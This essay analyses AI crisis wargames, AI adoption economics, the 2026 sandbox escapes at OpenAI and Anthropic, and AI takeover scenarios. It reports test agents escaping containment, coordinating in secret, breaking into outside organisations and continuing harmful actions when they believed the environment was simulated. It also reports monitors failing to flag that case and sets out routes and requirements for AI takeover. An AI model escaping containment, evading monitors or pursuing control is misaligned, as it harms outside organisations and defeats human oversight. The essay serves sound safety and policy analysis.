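The rules may account for part of this. The teams have victory conditions, and they often reach the final technology on the last turn. A team that waits then gives up its chance to win, whereas a real company that waits can still deploy the next year. Players did sometimes pause earlier in the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often led to better endings. To separate the two explanations, a facilitator could hide how many turns remain and see whether more teams wait.

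### What the designers put in

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page on *Intelligence Rising*, the game is meant to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions". Playing it can test the players' assumptions but cannot contradict the designers' assumptions, because those are built into the rules.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) lists among the game developers' key conclusions that problems with misinformation and bias will come well before very powerful AI. This may be true, but the game is poor evidence for it, because the rules already included a list of such "concerns" that AI products would trigger. The developers also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. That result does show that players rarely acted early enough, even when the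 game rewarded it.

The speed of AI progress is another assumption. The designers made it faster than their own median estimates, so that players would take rapid change seriously and the world's politics would still look familiar at the end. They say that by 2024 the accelerated version had turned out more accurate than they expected. This is a reasonable defence of the technology tree, although it rests on their own comparison. But a correct guess about how quickly AI improves is not evidence for the game's political outcomes, such as the country in second place launching an attack, which happened in "quite a few" games.

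The game's designers also acknowledge that its company roles go to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although small start-ups produced much of the real innovation. They explain that in early trials, teams without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had little to do and hardly changed the outcome. They have also changed the rules when players found something missing, for example by adding a mechanism for computing power at one participant's request. Computing power had become so contested that China seized Taiwan's chip factories in about a third of recent games.

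Tabletop exercises helped to shape the scenario *AI 2027*, which now sets the pace of the AI Futures exercise. A session that ends much as the scenario does is therefore weak support for either the scenario or the exercise. The organisers do not claim to have solved this problem, and *AI 2027* describes predicting superhuman AI as "an impossible task".

Two variants of the AI Futures exercise come close to changing one assumption at a time, as the CSIS games about Taiwan did. In one, an unusually capable and worried American government led an international pause, and the human side won easily. In the other, the capable and worried government was China's, and the AIs won. The different outcomes are plausible, since the United States had more computing power and more allies to bargain with. But the comparison rests on one session of each variant, and an organiser thought a bolder Chinese player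 might have done better.

### Playing something smarter than oneself

Adler acknowledges that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and expected a real one to make better plans. A colonel who plays a French general can study how French generals think, but nobody has observed a system more capable than any person. The AI's player also has half an hour to plan what a very large number of copies of the system might do over months.

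This weakness affects some results more than others. If the human side wins, it may only be because the person playing the AI missed a move that a more capable system would have found. But if the AI side wins with a plan that a person thought of, a more capable system could presumably think of it too, so the plan deserves attention.

The facilitator, however, must decide whether the plan would work. Suppose the AI's player announces that he will persuade a general to hand over control of a missile base. The facilitator has never seen a superhuman persuader either. If he allows the move because the AI is supposed to be brilliant, he is making what Rubel called a hand wave, and a victory for the AI shows only that the facilitator believes in superhuman persuasion. If he records such rulings, analysts can later replay the game with the doubtful moves failing and see whether the AI still wins.

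Organisers could also strengthen the AI's side by giving the role to five specialists instead of one person, allowing them a day for each round, and showing them the other teams' secret orders. This would not simulate a superintelligence, but if the human side still won, the result would be slightly more informative.

RAND avoids the problem by having nobody play the AI, but then the AI cannot respond to the players. If they decide to cut off the data centres in one region, no opponent can move the AI agents elsewhere first. Robot Insurgency can therefore show what officials would want to know and do, but it shows much less about whether their measures would work against an adaptive adversary.

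### Who was in the room

The Intelligence Rising study offers limited evidence, even though it draws on almost 200 hours of play. According to the 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the study, listed the lessons they remembered and then sorted them into groups together. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The study therefore reports most results as "often" or "in most games", and readers cannot work out how much more often teams attacked when they were behind.

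The players were also a narrow group. At least 39 of the games included people working or training to work in AI development or governance. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in AI risk. Of the 35 games played in person, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore.

This matters most for the study's claims about China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as steady and at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. The facilitators write that over the years they became more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. They also note that their players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were less comfortable in Chinese roles. So the facilitators may have changed their minds about China partly by watching Westerners imagine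 how it would act, much as imagining an election result swayed the people in Carroll's experiment.

The organisers answer that expert players make the moves more realistic, and that the game is mainly for teaching. The point about experts is sound for technical moves, such as stealing an AI model from a rival. It is weaker for the behaviour of governments, and experts who already fear a race may be more likely to play one out. The organisers also report that the game often changes players' beliefs about AI, but so far their only evidence is their own impressions. A separate study using surveys and interviews is under way.

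RAND recruited more people with government experience, but not in every run. Its participant table for Robot Insurgency adds up to 50 people: 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts. In the third run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts playing members of the National Security Council. RAND looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so a real crisis meeting would probably include more people who had never thought about rogue AI.

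Smith and colleagues defend this mixture because they think that American policy on very advanced AI will develop mostly through crises, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of expertise will matter. Their two-hour exercise needs no preparation, so it can reach many different groups, and they plan to look for trends once they have run it enough times. Rich Girven, a co-author of RAND's pandemic report, argues that the exercises bring structured feedback to a field that is still largely speculative.

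A scripted wargame about advanced AI gives feedback only about its players, because the script does not change when they are wrong about AI. This feedback is still useful when players notice something missing from their own government. After playing Robot Insurgency, for example, an official can make a few phone calls to find out whether anyone has a list of the country's networked robots and the authority to switch them off.

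## AI deployment plans in practice

A law firm's decision to "use AI for legal research" is about as detailed as an order to "cross the river at dawn". Someone still has to choose a tool, decide who checks its answers and set a price for a memo that took one hour instead of four. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will absorb AI slowly, because a technology passes through several stages before it changes how people work.

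In an example from a Jotwell review, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor class most advances in generative AI so far as inventions and consider diffusion a distant goal. In slides for a talk on the argument, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

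### Faster drafts, slower results

Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a memo. An AI tool drafts it in minutes, but she spends an hour checking the draft, and one draft in five is so poor that she has to start again. She now averages 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours per memo, so the tool saves more than half her time. If she has to read every case the draft cites, checking takes three hours, her average rises to 3.8 hours, and the tool saves only 12 minutes. She would save much more time if the model made fewer mistakes, or made them easier to spot, but faster drafting would not change either figure.

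Software developers leave records of their work, so researchers can measure this effect. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

The gap is what a planner would expect from a supply chain in which only one stage has improved. If writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, releases grow by a factor of

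1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. At that share, even if code could be written instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The calculation is rough because it uses the highest estimate for activity and treats activity as speed, although some of the extra code may be unnecessary.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found a similar gap in what companies reported. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up their use of agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

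Sales of AI have grown very fast. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 the figure was above $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. The share of American firms using AI also rose, from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to census answers cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

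If diffusion means buying the tools, these figures make it hard to call it a distant goal. They are weaker evidence of whether the tools pay off, because a company that pays for code it never releases still adds to OpenAI's revenue. The claim that organisations change slowly has held up better than the claim that they adopt slowly, but it could still prove wrong. Firms that began scaling agents in 2025 may need another year before any benefit shows in their profits, and a survey taken today cannot distinguish a delayed benefit from no benefit.

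### Tests that were supposed to be cut off

Companies test how well a new model can hack by letting it attack practice targets with some of its usual safeguards switched off. This is safe only if the test environment, called a sandbox, is cut off from the outside world. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had sandboxes that turned out not to be.

OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand and intended the agents it tested there to work without contact with each other. In July, agents under test escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

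| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
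| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led to the agents | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |
| 25 July | The investigation continued | Stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

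About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the alert that led to the agents' discovery. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) shows that the victim detected the intrusion before OpenAI did but did not know whose model was responsible.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had responded, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

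A second assumption, that every task had a solution, also failed. The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for answers. Either way, the assumption belonged on the list of things that had to be true, and someone could have checked it before the agents started.

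Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. It stopped all its hacking tests the day the review began and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

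In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In a letter written when the earliest known incident was from April, US Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

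Containment failed at the two companies for different reasons. Anthropic's failure was friction in Clausewitz's sense. A setting was wrong, and the two organisations involved each thought the environment was closed. A checklist could have caught the error. OpenAI's sandbox had passed its tests, but the agents inside kept looking for unknown flaws, much as a Red commander looks for weaknesses in a plan. A sandbox that passed last year's tests may not contain a more capable model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment under current systems.

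Anthropic also had to give up the explanation it offered in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later re-ran parts of the worst case, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, and edited the evidence to make the outside world look more real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

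### What the companies paused

Both companies paused training as well as testing. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks. OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped hacking tests of unreleased models and the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. It had restarted the tests and most of the training by 31 August.

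Despite the repairs, on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run again reached an outside service it was not supposed to use, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents probed US government websites during the summer. The public learned of the probing only in late September.

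Discovery and notice need separate deadlines. Anthropic took months to find the first signs, then four days to notify the organisations. A rule that requires a company to report within 72 hours of discovery would not have shortened the first delay.

### Working out one sentence

Before July, either company could have described its tests in one sentence: "The system runs isolated and will be stopped if it misbehaves." The table turns that sentence into a plan people could carry out. The assignments are invented, but several follow rules the companies have since adopted.

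| Part of the plan | Who | What | When | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The system" | The head of testing | Lists every model and test covered, including unreleased models and tests by outside firms | Before the first run | A run that is not on the list cannot start |
| "runs isolated" | An engineer who did not build the sandbox | Tries to reach the internet, the company's network and other runs from inside | Before every run | A dated log in which every attempt failed |
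| "if it misbehaves" | Safety and security staff together | Write down which signs count, such as messages between separate runs | Before the first run | A harmless imitation of each sign sets off an alert |
| "will be stopped" | The responder on call, without asking permission | Ends the run unless she can show that the alert is false | Within 30 minutes, or automatically if she does not answer | The log shows the times of the alert and the stop |
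| Starting again | A manager with no stake in the run's deadline | Approves the restart and states what has changed | After staff know the cause | A signed record |

Both companies failed on the first row, even though it looks like paperwork. OpenAI already used monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, but says it mainly overlooked tests run by outside firms.

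The change in the fourth row reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the people on call needed a reason to stop the test, and they did not think they had one. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI aims to page someone within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, but that may still be too slow. An hour could pass before anyone stops a run, and the agents in July exchanged an average of about 550 messages and files an hour. OpenAI is working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect.

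False alarms are the main weakness of any such rule. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents, its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, and one agent is breaking out. The responders get 50 false alerts and one true one, and someone who dismisses them all is right 98% of the time. Anthropic has seen a version of this in training, where human reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false positives. A company that wants its staff to stop runs has to make stopping less disruptive, for instance by saving a run's progress so that it can resume after a false alarm.

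A second monitor helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of the three main incidents, the ones that review a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had reasoned that its environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted that reasoning. An alarm based only on network traffic would complement them better than another monitor that reviews the same reasoning.

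### Replays and rehearsals

That trial was a replay, the main kind of incident response test the two companies have published. They run a monitor on the records of a past incident to see when it would have raised the alarm. OpenAI found that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.

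These results are encouraging, but they overstate how well the monitors would catch a new incident, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this one. The replay also doesn't test how people would respond. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and on 27 June the responders were alerted, found the message board and let the test continue.

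Hugging Face discovered a different gap during its emergency. Its staff wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and finished in hours. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand. An afternoon's rehearsal with an old attack log would have revealed the same problem.

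A company could rehearse the stopping rule just as easily. The government exercises on AI crises test ministers and advisers, but this rehearsal would test the engineer on call and her counterpart at the outside testing firm. A colleague could plant a harmless imitation of forbidden contact in a real test at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning them, and time how long the run takes to stop. He should repeat the exercise on different shifts and publish both the slowest time and the average.

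Real near misses can serve the same purpose if someone records them. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Such a log would have shown the late May sighting to the people who decided on 27 June to let the test run.

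## AI takeover scenarios under the same tests

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 attacked one company, and staff began shutting them down about a week later. A takeover scenario describes how AI systems might go much further and gain control over people against their will. No such takeover has ever happened, so people who worry about one rely on a general argument and on stories that spell it out.

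The argument that AI could take over has three parts. Companies will build AI systems that can plan and do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of these systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours. If they try to achieve those goals, they will have enough of an advantage in numbers, speed or skill to win. Anyone who accepts all three parts should expect that people could lose control, even without knowing how. This is a reasonable way to argue, just as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which move will beat him.

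### Several hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky defended the third part in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that AI systems had turned on people and were working together, and left aside why they would. Karnofsky thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could win by outnumbering us, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than any person.

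Karnofsky's estimate depends on training an AI system taking far more computing power than running it. If training takes C units of computing and running one copy for a year takes c, the developer can afterwards use the same computers to run C ÷ c copies for a year. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036. The result is several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Each copy could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Together they could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies to hold property for them.

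This shows how many copies could run, but not that they would all be on one side. If different companies' systems have different aims, some may help people catch the others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power will not help if AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs against that of people. That is true, but it makes coordination a fourth part of the argument, which needs its own evidence.

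### *AI 2027*, graded by its writers

*AI 2027* turns the argument about AI takeover into a specific sequence of events, much as a military staff turns a vague order into a detailed plan. Its writers began in the present and repeatedly asked "what would happen next", one period at a time, until they reached an ending. In the "race" ending, the American government uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and build robots. The AI deceives the government and uses persuasion to keep the build-up running smoothly. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon and carries on industrialising. In the other ending, the United States brings its computing power under central control, adds outside oversight and slows down. The writers call their story "one of many possible futures" and promise prizes for the best alternatives.

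Because the early steps have dates and numbers, the writers could check them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, with most of the descriptive ones on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on a well-known coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. The scenario also put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead seemed to be two months at most.

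In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This grade is not directly comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had gone badly. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasters define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

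The forecasters judged the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, "very on-point", and the one on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government merges the country's AI projects, and the leading American company secures itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. As far as the forecasters can tell, neither has happened. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in an opinion survey.

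This record is respectable, even allowing for the writers grading their own work. But it covers revenue, computing power and coding, and includes no step in which an AI takes power from people. Several of the wrong predictions concern how governments, rival companies and the public behave. The race ending depends on such behaviour, because the government has to keep trusting the AI and its opponents have to fail.

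Some readers give the scenario extra credit because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published an earlier one in 2021 about the five years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, the earlier scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024, but the restrictions came in 2022. The record is impressive, but like the famous wargame predictions, it became well known because it was accurate.

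### What a planner would ask

A military planner would ask the same questions about each step in these accounts as about a river crossing. The table lists broad answers.

| Question | Cold Takes | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| What resources does the AI need? | Servers and property that nobody can shut down, then factories and weapons | Robots and factories, which people build for it |
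| How long does it take? | No timetable | As long as it takes to build enough robots |
| Which people does it depend on? | Allies who rent servers and own property on its behalf | Officials, and workers whom robots have not yet replaced |
| Who would notice? | People see some warning signs, but the AIs mostly behave until they can win | Some people work against it and are discredited |
| What follows a failure? | The AIs combine or switch methods | The AI's hold on the government makes a shutdown very unlikely |

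The answers in the last two rows are the weakest. Karnofsky compares the AIs to revolutionaries, who can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. He also expects scattered incidents beforehand, and defenders can learn from each one. The ten-step plan showed that retries are worth much less when a failure exposes the planner. But exposure does not always end an AI's development, since OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed training after their pauses in the summer of 2026.

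It is harder to say who would notice a takeover if nothing resembling an attack takes place. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux discusses a model he built with the mathematician Alvin Moon of how people might gradually lose their ability to shape the future by handing decisions to machines. In that case, no failed takeover attempt would alert people to the danger.

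Defenders can ask about resources and dependence too, and they can start before anyone has built a dangerous system. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends examining where an organisation uses an AI system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. Suppose a power company uses one to schedule repairs. The system has to read fault reports, but it does not need to be able to switch off a substation. An engineer cannot check a claim as vague as "AI gains control of the grid", but can look up this system's permissions in an afternoon.

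### Electricity, repairs and chips

The third question in the table, about dependence on people, shows the effect of working out a single step. An AI that controlled its data centres but had no willing human workers would still need electricity, repairs and, eventually, new chips. The times in the last column are rough guesses.

| What must continue | What people do now | What machines would have to do | When a stoppage starts to hurt |
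|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, supply fuel and repair lines | The same work outdoors, in any weather | Hours to weeks |
| Repairs | Replace failed parts in data centres, cooling systems and networks | Find faults and handle parts designed for human hands | Weeks to months |
| Chip supply | Run chip factories and their many specialised suppliers | Run the whole chain, including the suppliers | Years |

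A chip shortage would take the longest of these to matter because an AI can keep using the chips it already has. If 10% of the working chips fail each year and none are replaced, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% still work after five years. An electricity shortage would stop the AI long before that.

Robots could in principle do all of this work, but they also wear out and need chips and electricity of their own. Imagine that a robot works for 20,000 hours before it wears out and spends 8,000 of them helping to maintain the power supply, data centres and factories, which leaves 12,000 for building new robots. If building a robot takes 10,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining and the parts, the fleet can replace itself and grow. If it takes 15,000 hours, each generation is a fifth smaller than the last. A planner can learn very little about which case applies from a factory that quickly assembles robots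 from parts people made elsewhere.

An AI might avoid the problem for a time by deceiving or threatening people into working, though they might then stop, make deliberate mistakes or tell someone. It could also make do with less. Karnofsky points out that a large population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, and fewer computers need less power. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, who led the study of Intelligence Rising, lists five things an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He thinks it needs all five to operate across the world, but could survive in one region with only some of them. An AI that hides in one region would be dangerous, but it would not yet have taken over.

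*AI 2027* deals with the problem by having its AI wait until robots can replace people before it gets rid of them. This makes it a better plan than any story in which the AI kills everyone while it still needs them to keep the power on. But it also requires people to first build a robot economy that can run without them, and they could stop while they are building it.

They might see the robots and not mind, since in the scenario people wanted the build-up anyway. RAND expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, but warns in a paper on robotics that millions of them could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A planner would therefore leave the step in the scenario and add a condition that must come first and a sign to watch, such as the share of a power company's or chip factory's repairs that machines complete with no person on site.

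### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in 2025, examines whether an AI could cause human extinction, a harder outcome to bring about than takeover. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived to rebuild.

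The team examined three ways an AI might cause human extinction. They found no plausible way to do it with nuclear weapons, even if the AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They thought an engineered pandemic was a plausible threat but could not determine how likely it was to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases could, if someone manufactured them on an enormous scale without being stopped.

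The team also identified four things that an AI would need:

| Condition | Why the AI needs it |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | None of the routes would happen by accident |
| Control of key physical systems | Someone or something has to make and use the means |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people | It needs their help, and needs them not to notice |
| The ability to survive without human maintainers | It has to finish the task after society has collapsed |

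Vermeer concludes that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but is not absurd to consider. He opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger, and would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the gases, improve pandemic monitoring and invest in AI safety research.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study a set of wargames, but no opposing players took part, so it was closer to a supply staff's feasibility analysis. The article's long quotations from the report are less reassuring than a summary like "AI can't kill us all". The report describes the greenhouse gas route as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although its authors were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. On the fourth condition, they write that if enough people died,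 the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

The study is weaker evidence about takeover than about extinction. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes people being enslaved or forcibly contained, and an AI that ruled over people could make them maintain its power stations. It would not have to find every isolated village. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons removes one route to extinction but leaves open whether an AI could gain power by threatening to use them.

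### A missing route and a missing requirement

Vermeer's hypothesis treats the failure to describe a working scenario as evidence that people are safe. A sceptic might go further than Vermeer and conclude from the nuclear result that the whole argument is empty, because a story about how AI would kill everyone failed when three researchers worked through it.

Karnofsky answered this kind of objection in advance. He offers his examples only as illustrations and says that AIs could "mix-and-match" methods, so people should not count on any one way of stopping them. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, made a related reply to Vermeer in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that once people have lost control, an AI would have no reason to hurry and could choose any plan. The RAND report acknowledges that a capable adversary might use several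 methods together.

Which side is right depends on what the failed step was for. Suppose that there are ten possible routes to some goal, that each has an independent 20% chance of being workable, and that all of them also need the same thing, such as a power supply that does not depend on people. If the chance of having that is s, the chance that at least one route works is

s × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.89s

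With s at 10%, this is 8.9%. If a critic proves that one of the ten routes is impossible, the chance falls only to 8.7%. Showing that s should be 5% halves it to 4.5%. Even with an unlimited number of routes, the chance cannot rise above s. These numbers are invented, but they show why defenders of the argument can reasonably dismiss the loss of a single route but not a challenge to a shared requirement.

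The chess comparison has the same limit. A grandmaster who loses his queen will find another way to beat a beginner, but if he has only his king left, he can't checkmate anyone, however well he plays.

RAND's four conditions are more useful than its three routes because they apply to every route. Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs will coordinate also applies to every route. The evidence for it is limited, but more than half of the agents in OpenAI's test joined the attack in July and the rest did not, which suggests that neither complete unity nor complete disunity is a safe assumption.

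A shared requirement can also change with time. If machines cannot keep a power grid running today, no plan that needs them to do so today can work. The Existential Risk Observatory's point about patience is strongest here, because an AI that already had control could wait for better robots. But that reply assumes the AI already has control. Before then, delay also gives people time to notice it and change their defences.

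### Friction on both sides

An argument that friction makes a takeover doubtful should also account for friction among the defenders. "We would just switch it off" is as vague as "the system will be stopped if it misbehaves", and covers far more computers. Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not know what to unplug first, and OpenAI took weeks to catch its own agents after first seeing them reach the internet.

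Gruetzemacher's plan for responding to a loss of control becomes harder to carry out as the incident becomes more severe. At the mildest level, operators isolate a system or trigger an automatic kill switch. At the next, governments shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. At the most severe, they shut down electrical power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Loss of power could affect life support for billions of people, so leaders will hesitate, and some incidents may develop faster than they can decide. The defenders then have to make sure the threat is gone before they turn anything back on, because dormant copies of the AI may be hidden on other machines.

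He therefore suggests spending money in advance to make shutdowns less harmful, for example by securing food and medicine supplies. A leader who knows that hospitals can manage for a week without the grid is more likely to order a shutdown. An AI that can work this out would have less reason to expect people to back down. The argument is sensible, but nobody has tested whether such preparations would deter an AI.

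Friction affects an attacking AI too. Its copies may work from different information, a human ally may change his mind, and a robot may break down where no other robot can reach it. Like the column of 30 vehicles, both an international shutdown and a secret plan that depends on worldwide surprise need many things to go right at once.

### What a cleverer planner would see

The hardest reply to assess is that people cannot judge these plans at all, because a more capable planner would see moves we do not. Schelling made the same point about human opponents, and it is a serious objection here. When Vermeer's team at RAND could not find a way for AI to do something, that partly reflected the limits of the three people looking.

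But the reply weakens some findings more than others. "We could not think of a way to deceive the inspectors" is weak evidence about an AI that is much better at deception. "There are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland" is less vulnerable to the reply, because cleverness cannot change how many warheads already exist. An AI that controlled industry might be able to build more, but would need time, materials and factories, which a planner can ask about.

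Gruetzemacher bases his proposed defences on this distinction. He wants systems to rely on physical and mathematical limits, such as equipment that acts only on a cryptographic code held by people. He draws on work by Vermeer and his RAND colleague Heitzenrater, who would use such limits to push an AI towards methods with a high chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. The AI would then probably target the weakest person in the chain, but it would have fewer options, and people would know which ones to watch.

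If someone answers every objection by saying that a superintelligence would find another way, no evidence can count against the claim. The same is true of a claim with no date. Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Even a 1% annual chance would compound to 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a decade without such a threat would hardly count against their claim. Sceptics who say that something always goes wrong are just as hard to refute. Vermeer's hypothesis was better because a single convincing scenario would have refuted it, and his team reported that one came close.

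Defenders of the argument can make it testable by stating which requirements all their routes to takeover share and when they expect AI systems to meet them. Engineers could then lock people out of a small data centre and its power plant for six months, leave robots to maintain them, and record every time someone had to go back in. If people had to return every week, anyone who had predicted that machines could run without people by that date would have to revise the forecast.

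Researchers could also measure replanning directly. They could give an AI model a harmless task in a sealed simulation, such as keeping a warehouse stocked, and block the ten ways of doing it one at a time without warning. If the model's success rate fell from 90% to almost nothing after two were blocked, "it would find another way" would be a poor description of that model. If the rate barely moved until the ninth, critics would have less reason to think that one broken step defeats a takeover scenario. In a separate run, the researchers could cut the simulated warehouse's only road, which all ten ways use, and check whether the model found a way that was not on the list.
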